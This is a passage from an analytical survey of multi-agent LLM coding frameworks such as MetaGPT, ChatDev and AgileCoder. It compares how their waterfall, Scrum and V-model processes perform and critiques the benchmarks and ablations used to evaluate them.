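| Engineer, product manager, architect | $1.20 | 143 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | $1.25 | 205 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | $1.39 | 191 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The improvement from total failure to a perfect score cost only 47 cents, but these averages come from two tasks. If a rater had given one program a 3 instead of a 4, the average would have dropped by half a point. Adding the project manager raised the score by 1.5 points when the team had an architect and did not change it otherwise. That could mean that distributing tasks only helps when there is a design to distribute, or it could be chance. The full team's programs also needed 2.5 corrections on average despite their perfect score, so the raters probably judged them after the corrections or used the top mark loosely.

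The engineer's failure on its own is also weak evidence for separate roles, because its instructions assume input from three earlier roles that the experiment removed. The table doesn't include the obvious alternative, a single agent that writes the requirements, then the design and then the code. As with ChatDev's ablation, the experiment removes the job titles and the work together. The falling number of corrections does suggest that planning before coding helps, whoever does it.

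MetaGPT's scores depended heavily on the underlying model. On five SoftwareDev tasks, it scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5, and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model for code. The procedures were the same in all three cases, but a weaker model writes weaker requirements and designs, which every later role builds on.

In another small test, Hong and colleagues replaced requests of about 13 words with more detailed ones of about 42 words. The average score rose only from 3.8 to 4.0, and they conclude that a short request is good enough. This may hold only for familiar programs. The product manager can fill in the missing rules of a brick breaker game because the language model's training covered them, but that training did not cover how a particular company handles its invoices.

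### Waterfall with a repair loop

MetaGPT goes through requirements, design, task assignment, coding and testing once, in that order, and each stage passes a document to the next. Hong and colleagues describe this as an assembly line. The process follows the waterfall model in its later sense of a single pass, and its handoffs are much closer to Royce's specifications than ChatDev's are. The repair loop covers only the code, so a failed test can't lead to changes in the design or the requirements.

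Ha and colleagues also group MetaGPT's reliance on documents with waterfall and the V-model, but they see an "Agile-like rhythm" in how its procedures lead agents through analysis, design, implementation, testing and deployment. These are waterfall's stages in the same order, and the framework passes through them once. MetaGPT's main design has no equivalent of repeated sprints or of customer review between them.

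MetaGPT's agile elements are smaller, such as user stories and the engineer's short cycle of coding and testing. In their appendix, Hong and colleagues also sketch something like Scrum's retrospective. After each project, every agent would summarize the feedback on what it received from the others, then use it to rewrite its own constraints before the next project. The version they evaluated learns nothing from one project to the next, and the sketched mechanism would change only the role instructions, not the document formats.

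The V-model is also a poor match, because the QA engineer starts only after receiving the code. The message pool would make this easy to change, since the QA engineer could subscribe to the requirements document and work at the same time as the architect.

MetaGPT has a rudimentary rule for shared code. The project manager makes each file a separate task, so two engineers would not normally write the same file in the first draft. Whether their files work together then depends on the interface definitions.

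Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users find it hard to interrupt an agent or to restart the process from a chosen point. They also say that MetaGPT lacks agents for user interfaces and still struggles with the complex requirements of real applications.

### What the products kept

DeepWisdom turned the framework into a commercial product, MetaGPT X (MGX), which debuted on the launch site Product Hunt in March 2025. Its successor is called Atoms, a name that, according to the product's website, stands for a further step, from building software to building a business.

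DeepWisdom's *What is MGX* introduces a team leader (Mike), a product manager (Emma), an architect (Bob), an engineer (Alex) and a data analyst (David). The product manager, architect and engineer were already in the 2023 paper, but its project manager and QA engineer are no longer included. According to the launch text on Product Hunt, the team leader coordinates tasks, which covers much of what the project manager did. No role obviously replaces the QA engineer, which may have been the easiest role to drop because the engineer had been writing and running tests since executable feedback was introduced.

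Atoms has added more roles, though few of them are for programming. Atoms' *Mike, AI Team Leader* lists a current team of eight, including Iris for market research, Sarah for search-engine optimization and Adrian for advertising. They still pass work on through documents, and the architect works from the product manager's requirements as in 2023. But the user now has to approve the direction, the scope, the technology and the launch before the team continues. This answers the old complaint that users could not easily interrupt the agents, and it restores the formal customer commitments that Royce wanted. A user who has to approve the requirements is also likely to notice if they describe a color meter instead of a drawing program.

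Atoms' *Introducing Race Mode* (2026) describes an option that lets up to four complete teams, usually with different models, build the same project in parallel. The software checks whether each result builds and runs, then ranks the results. The user picks one and Atoms deletes the others, so nobody has to merge anything. On the difficult part of a benchmark of 194 projects, the company reports that the success rate rose from 0.30 with one team to 0.85 with several. Four independent attempts, each with a 0.30 chance of success, would produce at least one success 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Much of the gain may therefore come from trying several times and choosing well, and four single agents might have achieved something similar.

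## 2024: AgileCoder, sprints and the dependency graph

### The charge against waterfall

ChatDev and MetaGPT go through the stages of development once and can't revise the plan after a failed test. In *AgileCoder*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2024) mainly criticize the two frameworks for this. They argue that both follow the waterfall model, while about 70 percent of professional teams use agile methods. Their framework, from the FPT Software AI Center in Vietnam, gives agents the roles of a Scrum team and builds a program over several sprints.

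The figure comes from a planning guide by the Project Management Institute, a professional association, and it probably overstates how common agile is. The institute's survey *Pulse of the Profession 2017* has a similar number. It found that 71 percent of organizations use agile approaches "sometimes, often, or always", which would include a company with one agile project and twenty waterfall projects. *Towards Shaping the Software Lifecycle with Methods and Practices* (Klünder, Busch and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Vijayasarathy and Butler in which 45.3 percent of development approaches were hybrids of several methods, 33.1 percent were agile and 13.8 percent were traditional.

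Most human teams have abandoned pure waterfall, though many still use parts of it. Their habits are a weak guide for agents. People work in short cycles largely because customers change their minds and because a mistake made in the first month is hard to correct in the tenth. Agents that build a small program in minutes can quickly start again. If sprints help agents, the more likely reasons are that each sprint gives the model less to do at once and that the next sprint can repair what the last one left broken.

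### Five roles

| Role in AgileCoder | Work | Nearest role in Scrum |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | Writes the product backlog and drafts each sprint backlog | Product Owner |
| Scrum Master | Comments on both backlogs and writes the final documentation | Scrum Master |
| Developer | Writes and changes the code | Developers |
| Senior Developer | Reviews the code | None |
| Tester | Writes tests and reports on the results | None |

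AgileCoder's role names follow Scrum more closely than its division of labor does. In Schwaber and Sutherland's *Scrum Guide*, the Developers write the sprint backlog themselves, and nobody else tells them how to carry it out. In AgileCoder, the Product Manager drafts it and then directs the Developer to start. AgileCoder also has a Senior Developer, which conflicts with Scrum's ban on hierarchies, and its Scrum Master approves plans rather than coaching people.

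The project's descriptions of these roles don't quite agree. FSoft-AI4Code's *AgileCoder*, the introduction to the source code, presents a task backlog as the key idea, "instead of assigning fixed roles to agents". But the code does assign fixed roles. Socket's *agilecoder*, a security company's page showing the contents of version 0.1.5, contains prompts for a Product Owner, a programmer, a code reviewer and a test engineer. The package also includes a copy of CAMEL's code and a component named `chat_chain.py`. AgileCoder therefore changes ChatDev's process more than its underlying mechanisms. Two agents at a time still talk until they agree, and a shared message pool like MetaGPT's stores the results.

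### One sprint

The to-do application happens to be one of the tasks on which Nguyen and colleagues tested AgileCoder. The request asks for a simple Python program in which users can add, edit, delete and categorize tasks and mark them as completed. The Product Manager turns the request into a product backlog with acceptance criteria, which are conditions that the finished work must meet. For the to-do application, an abridged version might look like this:

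```
PRODUCT BACKLOG            ACCEPTANCE CRITERIA
1  add a task              the new task appears in the list
2  mark a task as done     its status changes from open to done
3  delete a task           the program asks for confirmation first
4  filter by category      only tasks of that category appear
5  save and load           the tasks are still there after a restart
```

The Scrum Master comments on the list and may ask for changes. In the published package, which may differ from the version in the experiments, the reviewer must check that the team can do every task and that every criterion is clear and testable. A criterion such as "The program is easy to use" would fail. The reviewer raises only its most important objection.

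Each sprint then starts with planning. The Product Manager picks items from the product backlog for the sprint backlog, adds acceptance criteria, and considers the reviews of earlier sprints. The Scrum Master comments again. The first sprint of the to-do application might cover items 1 to 3.

In the development phase, the Developer writes the code and must include a docstring, a short description, in every function so that the other agents can follow it. The Senior Developer then reviews the code in three steps. It first looks for basic faults such as empty functions and missing imports, then checks the code against the sprint backlog, and finally checks it against the acceptance criteria and looks for remaining bugs. For the to-do application, the three steps might find an empty `delete_task`, a missing command for marking tasks as done, and a deletion that happens without confirmation.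 In the published package, each step produces one comment, which the Developer acts on before the next step begins. The three steps run at most twice per sprint, so a sprint produces at most six comments.

The Tester then writes test scripts and a plan for running them, including a command that starts the program itself. The framework works through the plan until something fails. The Tester reports the error, the Developer changes the code, and the two continue until the plan is complete.

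In the review phase, the Tester runs the software once more and writes a report. The Product Manager uses this report, the sprint backlog and the code to sort the tasks into completed, failed and incomplete. The accumulated results of all sprints so far are then compared with the product backlog and its acceptance criteria to decide whether another sprint is needed. If no further sprint is needed, the Scrum Master writes instructions for installing and running the program.

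Nguyen and colleagues give two accounts of who makes that decision. In their overview it is the Scrum Master, who repeats the cycle until the software is ready for delivery, but in their detailed description of the review phase it is the Product Manager. The published prompts fit the second account better, since the Product Owner receives the lists of done and undone work and plans the next sprint. The difference matters less than it would on a human team because both roles run on the same model. The decision depends mostly on the documents in the prompt, above all the acceptance criteria that the same model wrote at the start.

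### The dependency graph

A second sprint changes code that already works, and the changes can break it. AgileCoder uses a code dependency graph to choose which tests to run, because testing everything again would be slow and testing only the changed files would miss damage elsewhere. A program builds the graph from the code without running the code or calling the language model. Each file is a node, with an edge to every file it imports. AgileCoder updates the graph whenever the code changes.

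In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, `user_manager.py` depends on `user.py`. Suppose the project also has a file `app.py`, which shows the screen and imports `user_manager.py`:

```
app.py  →  user_manager.py  →  user.py
```

The files that can break after a change are the changed file and all files that depend on it, directly or through others. In the language of graphs, the latter are its ancestors. For a set F of changed files, the rule is:

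```
files to test  =  for every file n in F:  n itself, plus all ancestors of n
```

| Changed file | Files to test |
|---|---|
| `user.py` | `user.py`, `user_manager.py`, `app.py` |
| `user_manager.py` | `user_manager.py`, `app.py` |
| `app.py` | `app.py` |

AgileCoder uses the same graph to order its tests. Its testing plan follows reverse topological order, so each file is tested after the files it depends on, here `user.py`, then `user_manager.py`, then `app.py`. A mistake in `user.py` may make all three test scripts fail. Running the script for `user.py` first produces an error message close to the cause, so the Developer doesn't try to fix `app.py` unnecessarily.

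The published package doesn't seem to follow this plan. Its ordering function takes each test script in turn and lists the files it imports before the script itself. Since ordinary files don't import test scripts, the scripts normally come out in the order the program found them. A later line passes the list through a Python set, which removes duplicates and doesn't preserve order. If the version used in the experiments worked the same way, the test order can't explain any of the graph's benefit.

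AgileCoder also uses the graph for repairs. When a Python program crashes, it prints a traceback, the chain of calls that led to the error. AgileCoder takes the file names from the traceback, looks up related files in the graph, and gives the Developer those files. The alternative is to put the whole program into every prompt, which Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) list in their abstract as one of their main objections to earlier frameworks. The objection was strongest for models with small context windows, such as the GPT-3.5 version they used in 2024.

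### What import edges miss

Files can depend on each other without an import. Suppose `user.py` saves all users to a file, `users.json`, and a separate script prints a list of names from it:

```python
# users.json as user.py used to write it
#   [{"name": "Ada Lovelace"}]
# users.json after the change
#   [{"first_name": "Ada", "last_name": "Lovelace"}]

# report.py
import json

for user in json.load(open("users.json")):
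    print(user["name"])
```

After the change, `report.py` stops with an error because the field `name` no longer exists. Because `report.py` doesn't import `user.py`, the graph has no edge between them and the rule leaves `report.py` out of the retest. Programs that share a database table have the same problem. One of the test tasks, a program for managing customer records, stores everything in such a table.

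An edge also doesn't record what the code in one file assumes about the other. In the earlier example of a semantic conflict, `menu.py` imported `tasks.py` and called `complete(tasks, 0)` after the meaning of the number had changed. The graph would put `menu.py` on the list of files to test, which Git would not do, but the retest would expose the fault only if the Tester had written a test that completes the first task and checks that it is done.

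The published version reads only Python files and compares the imported names with those in the project's top folder, so a line such as `from models.user import User` creates no edge. This hardly matters for a program of four files, but it would matter for most professional projects. Nguyen and colleagues warn that keeping the graph up to date may take too many resources as a codebase grows.

### ProjectDev and the missing graph

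HumanEval and MBPP problems are too small to need a dependency graph, so Nguyen and colleagues built ProjectDev, a set of 14 larger tasks. They include games such as snake and 2048, a calculator, a video player, a QR code generator and the to-do application. The researchers generated three programs for each task with GPT-3.5. Developers with at least two years of Python experience then ran each program and checked it against a list of requirements. The to-do application, for example, should ask before deleting and load saved tasks at startup.

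AgileCoder defines executability as the percentage of these requirements that a program meets, or zero if it doesn't start, which is a stricter measure than ChatDev's. AgileCoder met 57.5 percent of the requirements and outscored both earlier frameworks, at an average cost of 44 cents per program.

Without the graph, the score fell to about 23 percent. This average leaves out 11 cases in which the prompt exceeded the model's context window, which never happened with the complete system. If those cases are 11 of the 42 runs and each counts as zero, the score without the graph is about 17 percent.

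This is by far the largest effect in the paper, but removing the graph changed several things at once. The Tester could no longer identify which files to retest, the order of the tests became arbitrary, and every prompt contained all the source code. The 11 overflows suggest that the longer prompts mattered a great deal. A model with a much larger context window would not have overflowed on programs of this size, so the graph's advantage would probably shrink, although irrelevant code might still worsen the model's output.

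The result also complicates the argument about waterfall. Without the graph, AgileCoder still had its sprints, five roles, review and tests, but it scored below the 32.8 percent that Nguyen and colleagues measured for ChatDev.

### Sprints, reviews and tests

The other ablations used only HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows the complete system's pass@1 and the points it lost without each component.

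| | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, MBPP | Claude 3 Haiku, HumanEval | Claude 3 Haiku, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 70.5 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| One sprint only | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| No generated tests | −8.3 | −5.3 | −6.1 | −4.5 |
| No code review | −1.6 | −5.5 | −4.3 | −3.8 |

Sprints made the smallest difference in all four columns. On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, the loss of 1.0 point is fewer than two problems out of 164, and the complete system's score varied by about 0.7 from run to run. The losses on MBPP, 2.5 and 2.1 points, are more convincing because MBPP has 427 problems and the variation between runs was much smaller, about 0.8 with GPT-3.5 and 0.3 with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. But these benchmarks are poorly suited to testing sprints, because a request for one short function has no parts to spread over several cycles, and a second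 sprint can only be another attempt at the same code.

Generated tests matter most in three of the four columns. With direct prompting, Claude 3 Haiku scored 75.9 on HumanEval and 80.4 on MBPP. AgileCoder without generated tests scored slightly lower, at 73.2 and 79.9. With this model, the roles, backlogs, reviews and additional sprints did not improve either score unless the agents also wrote tests. With GPT-3.5 on MBPP, however, the version without tests scored 75.6, against 52.2 for direct prompting. That baseline is surprisingly low, and part of the gap may come from how the researchers prompted the model or extracted its code.

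Nguyen and colleagues also merged the three review steps into a single prompt with all the same checks. This lowered HumanEval scores by 2.9 points with GPT-3.5 and 3.7 with Claude 3 Haiku. With GPT-3.5, the one-step version scored 67.7, below the 68.9 without any review. With Claude 3 Haiku, it beat having no review by 0.6 points, or one problem. So a Senior Developer with all the checks in one prompt was about as good as no Senior Developer, and the benefit came from splitting the checks into steps.

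No ablation removed the roles.

### Scrum without a customer

AgileCoder borrows Scrum's prioritized backlog, sprints, acceptance criteria, and reviews that feed into the next plan. Its Product Manager can put a failed feature back into the plan, whereas MetaGPT's repair loop can only change the code.

A Scrum team reviews each sprint with stakeholders, but AgileCoder leaves them out. The user types the request and waits for the program. Requirements don't change during the run. The published prompts restrict each sprint to items from the product backlog and forbid the Product Owner from inventing new tasks.

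On ProjectDev, all of AgileCoder's programs ran, but they missed more than 40 percent of the requirements and still passed the review phase. The agents compare the program with their own list of acceptance criteria, so they can't notice a feature that is missing from both. The request for the snake game is only "Create a snake game", while the evaluators' list includes a restart option, visual effects and animations. The published prompts also tell the Product Owner to keep animations out of the first sprint backlog. A customer who saw the program after the first sprint could have asked for them.

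The number of sprints is also small, averaging 1.64 per run on ProjectDev. Since every run has at least one sprint, at least 36 percent of the runs, about 15 of 42, must have stopped after one. The Product Owner is instructed in the package to plan at least two. In the runs that stopped after one sprint, AgileCoder went through planning, coding, review and testing once, which is hard to distinguish from waterfall with a good testing phase.

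Nguyen and colleagues list two further agile practices as future work, pair programming and continuous integration. In pair programming, one person types code while another checks it and thinks ahead. In continuous integration, programmers merge their changes into a common version very often, and automated tests check every merge. Scrum includes neither practice, but teams commonly add them. Klünder and colleagues describe a typical hybrid that takes pair programming and test-driven development from Extreme Programming, another agile method. They note that even this hybrid doesn't cover configuration management.

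On the project's website, FPT Software AI Center describes AgileCoder as already supporting continuous integration "seamlessly". This may refer to the retesting after each change, which resembles the testing half of continuous integration. But there is no parallel work to integrate, because only one Developer writes code and each sprint starts after the previous one finishes.

### Agile practice or dependency information

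AgileCoder's large gains come from the dependency graph and, on small problems, from generated tests. Neither is specific to agile development. MetaGPT writes and runs tests within a single pass, Royce planned for testing in 1970, and a graph of imports would work equally well in ChatDev. Sprints let AgileCoder use both more often, but the measured benefit of more than one sprint is 1.0 to 2.5 points.

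Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, compared the effects of a procedure and of dependency information more directly, although they used one agent and no sprints. They gave Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model running on consumer hardware, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. Each task comes with tests that passed before the fix and should still pass after it, and they counted how many of these tests the model's changes broke.

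| Instructions to the agent | Changes produced | Tests broken | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86 | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 31 |
| Test-first procedure | 75 | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 31 |
| Test-first procedure and a map of affected tests | 74 | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) | 29 |

The map is a text file that lists, for each source file, the tests that could break. The program that makes it uses a finer graph than AgileCoder's. Its nodes are functions, classes and tests, and its edges include calls as well as imports, with imports weighted lowest. The agent searches the map for the files it has changed, runs the listed tests, and fixes what it broke. Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check more than they need instructions for test-driven development.

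The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. Four changes account for 683 of the 799 tests that broke under the test-first procedure, and with the map the agent produced no change for those four problems. The share of changes that broke at least one test was 30 percent with the default instructions and 33 percent in both other setups. So the map may have prevented a few changes that broke many tests, partly because the agent gave up more often, without making ordinary changes safer. In a smaller trial with another model and 25 problems, an agent with the map solved 8 instead of 6.

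Results in both papers suggest that the gains come from dependency information rather than procedure, but AgileCoder's experiments don't test this properly. Nguyen and colleagues could have run ProjectDev with the graph and the tests but only one sprint, or given both tools to a single agent without roles.

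## 2024 to 2025: process models compared

Neither AgileCoder's experiments nor the frameworks' published scores show whether sprints beat a single pass through the stages. The MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgileCoder papers each test their own framework against one or both of the others, and in each paper its own framework won.

### Three tests, three winners

| Tested by the developers of | Score | MetaGPT | ChatDev | AgileCoder |
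|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Human rating from 1 to 4 | 3.75 | 2.25 | not tested |
| ChatDev | Quality from 0 to 1 | 0.152 | 0.395 | not tested |
| AgileCoder | Share of requirements met | 7.7% | 32.8% | 57.8% |

MetaGPT scores well above ChatDev in the test by Hong and colleagues. But it scores less than half as much as ChatDev in the *ChatDev* paper's test, and less than a quarter as much in the test by Nguyen and colleagues.

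Much of the disagreement comes from the word "executability", which the three papers use differently. A Gomoku game that runs but never declares a winner would count as fully executable under ChatDev's measure. It would probably score 2 out of 4 under MetaGPT's, and 40 percent under AgileCoder's if it met four of ten requirements.

In ChatDev's own test, its lead over MetaGPT is mostly in executability, or whether the programs start (0.88 against 0.41). Their scores were closer on completeness (0.56 against 0.48) and consistency (0.80 against 0.76).

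Startup failures also largely explain MetaGPT's score of 7.7 percent in AgileCoder's test, where a program that doesn't start scores zero. Nguyen and colleagues counted 32 errors in MetaGPT's 42 programs and 6 in ChatDev's 42. If each error means one program failed to start, MetaGPT's ten working programs met about 32 percent of their requirements on average, and ChatDev's 36 met about 38 percent. The fourfold gap between their overall scores would then come almost entirely from startup crashes, which can be caused by something as minor as a missing import.

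The groups also used different models. MetaGPT's developers ran it on GPT-4, while the other two groups used the weaker GPT-3.5. The token counts raise a further doubt about whether everyone tested the same software in the same way:

| Average tokens per program, counted by the developers of | MetaGPT | ChatDev | AgileCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 31,255 | 19,292 | |
| ChatDev | 29,279 | 22,949 | |
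| AgileCoder | 3,029 | 7,440 | 36,818 |

MetaGPT used about a tenth as many tokens in AgileCoder's test as in the other two tests. That is less than half the output tokens alone that its agents generated per project in the MetaGPT developers' own run. Either MetaGPT often stopped early in AgileCoder's test, or the researchers counted only some of its tokens.

AgileCoder beat ChatDev, but it also used five times as many tokens and cost almost four times as much. ChatDev could have used that many tokens to write five programs and keep the best one, though nobody tested this.

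The task sets are also small. Hong and colleagues used seven tasks, so raising one rating by a point raises the average by 0.14. Their appendix gives averages of 2.1 and 3.9 for what appear to be the same seven tasks, instead of 2.25 and 3.75. AgileCoder used 14 tasks. ChatDev's developers drew on a collection of 1,200 descriptions, but every completeness and executability percentage they report for their own framework is a multiple of 0.5, which would be an odd coincidence with 1,200 programs but is expected with 200.

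Most of the disagreement disappears on the shared benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. With GPT-3.5, Nguyen and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 61.8 for ChatDev and 62.8 for MetaGPT on HumanEval, a difference of fewer than two problems. On MBPP, the two scored 74.8 and 74.7. AgileCoder scored higher than both, with 70.5 on HumanEval and 80.9 on MBPP.

The measured gain from each framework depends on the baseline score for the model alone. Nguyen and colleagues got 52.2 on MBPP by prompting GPT-3.5 directly, while Lin and colleagues, discussed next, got 77.5 from GPT-3.5 on a set of the same size. Against the higher baseline, ChatDev and MetaGPT would be slightly worse than no framework, and AgileCoder's lead would shrink from 29 points to 3. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the 25-point gap between their baselines is larger than nearly every effect that the frameworks'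 developers measured.

### One set of agents, three processes

A fair comparison of processes keeps the model, the agents and the tests the same and changes only how the agents work together. In *SOEN-101*, Lin and colleagues did this with FlowGen, a system with a requirement engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester, all running on GPT-3.5 with nearly the same instructions in every version.

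- In the waterfall version, the four agents work in that order, and the developer gets the results of the tests and can repair the code.
- In the test-driven version, the tester writes the tests after the design and before the code.
- In the Scrum version, all four agents first comment on the problem in a shared buffer, where everyone can read the comments. A Scrum Master turns the discussion into user stories for each role. The four then work in sequence, and another meeting decides whether to release the code or repair it.

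In every version, other agents review each product before the next stage begins. For example, the architect and the tester comment on the requirements document, and the requirement engineer rewrites it. The tester has about four tests per problem before the review and about six after it. If the code still fails after three rounds of repair, the whole process starts again. The agents never see the benchmark's own tests.

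The scores below are averages over five runs. HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET have around 100 test cases for each problem.

| Average pass@1 | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 64.4 | 49.8 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Waterfall | 69.5 | 59.4 | 76.3 | 51.1 |
| Test-driven | 69.8 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| Scrum | 75.2 | 65.5 | 82.5 | 56.7 |

Scrum beat direct prompting on all four benchmarks, including by about 18 of 164 problems on HumanEval. The waterfall and test-driven versions also beat direct prompting on HumanEval but scored slightly below it on MBPP, where the differences are small enough to be chance. These two versions scored within two points of each other on every benchmark, so the order of coding and testing hardly mattered.

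Lin and colleagues then removed one activity at a time. Removing the tests lowered the scores by 17 to 56 percent, or 12 to 39 points:

| Average pass@1 | HumanEval, all activities | HumanEval, no testing | MBPP, all activities | MBPP, no testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 69.5 | 30.5 | 76.3 | 52.6 |
| Test-driven | 69.8 | 57.9 | 76.8 | 59.5 |
| Scrum | 75.2 | 61.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

Without testing, every version did worse than direct prompting, which scored 64.4 and 77.5. Requirements, design and review alone made the code worse, and adding tests more than made up the loss.

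Removing the requirements, the design or the code review changed the scores by at most three points in either direction. Seven of the nine removals lowered the score on HumanEval, and seven of the nine raised it on MBPP. This is roughly what one would see if these activities made no difference.

Sprint meetings added 1.6 points to the score of FlowGen's Scrum version on HumanEval and 3.1 on MBPP. This explains only part of its lead over the waterfall version, which is 5.7 points on HumanEval and 6.2 on MBPP. Without the meetings, the Scrum version follows much the same sequence as the waterfall version, but its prompts use agile terms such as "user story" instead of "requirement". The wording of the prompts may therefore account for the remaining 4.1 points on HumanEval and 3.1 on MBPP.

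CodeT (Chen and colleagues, 2023), a method without roles, did about as well as Scrum. It has the model write several solutions and several tests, and keeps the solution that passes the most tests. Lin and colleagues ran it with the same model and settings, and it scored 75.7, 66.9, 79.9 and 56.7 on the four benchmarks. Only the difference on MBPP, where Scrum scored 82.5, is statistically significant. When the developer in the Scrum version also wrote several solutions and used tests to choose one, the scores rose by one to four points.

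### When stricter code fails

Lin and colleagues looked into why the waterfall and test-driven versions lost points on MBPP. Problem 582 asks for a function that checks whether a dictionary is empty. A dictionary in Python is a table that maps keys to values. This is a shortened version of what they found:

```python
# the benchmark's test; {10} is a set, not a dictionary
assert my_dict({10}) == False

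# direct prompting
def my_dict(d):
    return len(d) == 0

# waterfall and test-driven versions
def is_dict_empty(d):
    if not isinstance(d, dict):
        raise TypeError("expected a dictionary")
    return not d
```

The one-line answer passes because `len` works on sets as well as dictionaries. The more careful answer fails because the test calls `my_dict`, and no function has that name any more. Even with the old name restored, the function would stop with an error, because the test gives it a set and it accepts only dictionaries.

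Lin and colleagues say that all three FlowGen versions would pass more than 90 percent of every benchmark after correcting for problems of this kind, and that direct prompting would improve less. They therefore regard FlowGen's published scores as a lower bound.

This is fair for the type check, since the task asked for a dictionary and the test is wrong. It is less fair for the name, because the benchmark gives the agents the function's signature, meaning its name and inputs, and the waterfall team should not have changed it. `is_dict_empty` is a better name only if no other code already calls `my_dict`. In a real project, the change would break every file that uses the function.

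Scrum's advantage may also come partly from writing less defensive code. Lin and colleagues counted how often the generated code handles exceptions, which are errors a program can catch while it runs. On HumanEval, the waterfall version did so 0.37 times per ten lines, the Scrum version 0.15 times, and direct prompting almost never. The order was the same on MBPP. If unrequested exception handling lowers benchmark scores, the Scrum version would score higher than the waterfall version even if its meetings made no difference.

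Some of that caution is useful to users. Removing the design stage reduced the amount of exception handling by 20 to 43 percent, and removing code review reduced it by 15 to 27 percent. Both activities change the code in a way that pass@1 does not measure.

### Whole classes

Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025) studied the generation of classes instead of single functions in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*. They work in the same laboratory at Concordia University in Montreal that produced FlowGen. A class is a group of functions, called methods, that work on the same data. For the to-do application, a class might hold the list of tasks and have methods to add a task, complete one and return the open ones.

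The ClassEval benchmark contains 100 classes with an average of 33 tests each. For each class, the model gets a skeleton with the name, inputs, purpose and example results of each method. A solution counts as correct at the class level only if every method passes.

Shafin and colleagues gave these tasks to a waterfall team of four agents, whose developer could repair the code up to three times after testing. They tried three models, with and without each stage:

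| Share of classes fully correct | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Full waterfall | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Without requirements | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Without design | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Without testing | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

With both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the full waterfall process reduced the number of classes solved by 14 out of 100. Shafin and colleagues ran each setup once, so differences of two or three classes between the ablations mean little, but a drop of 14 with both models is hard to attribute to chance.

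The abstract instead reports changes of −37.8 percent for GPT-4o mini, −39.8 percent for DeepSeek and +9.5 percent for Claude, averaged over all four waterfall variants, including the three with a stage missing. For the full process, the changes are −40, −30 and +5 percent. The average overstates DeepSeek's loss because the version without testing did so badly, and most of Claude's apparent gain comes from the version without design.

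Claude's result fits the pattern once its incomplete answers are taken into account. In 49 of its 100 direct answers, the class that the tests needed was missing, so the 21 correct classes came from about 51 usable answers. If the other answers had been complete and equally good, direct prompting would have scored about 0.41, and waterfall would have lowered Claude's score more than it lowered the other two models' scores. Waterfall reduced the number of missing classes to two, but checking that each reply contains the right class would do this with less computation.

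Shafin and colleagues inspected the failures by hand to find out why waterfall did worse. Direct prompting had produced no failures from over-strict input checks with any of the three models. The full waterfall process produced nine with GPT-4o mini and six each with DeepSeek and Claude, so the dictionary problem returned on a larger scale. Logical errors increased much more, from 35 to 51 for GPT-4o mini and from 29 to 52 for DeepSeek. These include wrong algorithms, badly handled special cases, and code that violates explicit instructions in the task. Such violations rose from 2 to 12 with GPT-4o mini.

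One likely reason is that the developer works from a rewritten version of the task. The requirement engineer rewrites the task as a requirements document, the architect rewrites that as a design, and the developer writes the code from the design. Each ClassEval skeleton is already a precise specification, and each rewrite can lose an example or change a return type. MetaGPT's message pool was meant to prevent this kind of distortion. The ablations don't test this explanation, since all of them keep at least one document between the skeleton and the developer.

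The benefits in code quality were modest, and few users would accept 14 fewer working classes to get them. Shafin and colleagues used SonarQube, a program that looks for quality problems without running the code, and concluded that waterfall gives cleaner and more maintainable code. Inconsistencies in style and convention became rarer with every language model. But maintainability problems hardly changed under the full process, falling 3 percent for GPT-4o mini and rising 3 percent for DeepSeek and 5 percent for Claude.

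### Eleven projects at a Bosch subsidiary

Ha and colleagues compared processes on complete programs that people use, whereas FlowGen and the ClassEval study measure code that other software calls. They ran their study at a Bosch subsidiary in Ho Chi Minh City, a software company with over 1,500 employees, but the 11 projects were small. Seven were games, such as Tetris and Hangman, and the others included an expense tracker and a QR code generator.

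The researchers built waterfall, V-model and Agile teams in MetaGPT and ran each team once on each of 11 projects with each of four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner. This gave 132 runs. The waterfall team goes through its stages once and cannot return from testing to coding. The V-model team has separate agents for unit, integration and acceptance tests. The Agile team goes through all stages in every sprint, and a Sprint Manager keeps the documents and versions of the code.

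| Median per project | Agile | V-model | Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by people that failed | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Bugs found by AI, per test case | 35.6% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| Running time | 450 s | 226 s | 118 s |
| Files | 37 | 19 | 13 |
| Lines of code | 578 | 934 | 475 |

A median of 100 percent means at least half of the waterfall programs failed everything people tried. Most of those programs probably didn't start or stopped almost immediately, and one round of repair often fixes that kind of failure.

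The V-model's results are the most surprising because the model is built around checking. Its AI-written tests found a bug in only about one test case in twelve, while people saw nine out of ten tests fail. Ha and colleagues suggest that the agents wrote superficial tests because they had no chance to refine them. The three test agents added work but little information, and the V-model team wrote about twice as much code as the waterfall team.

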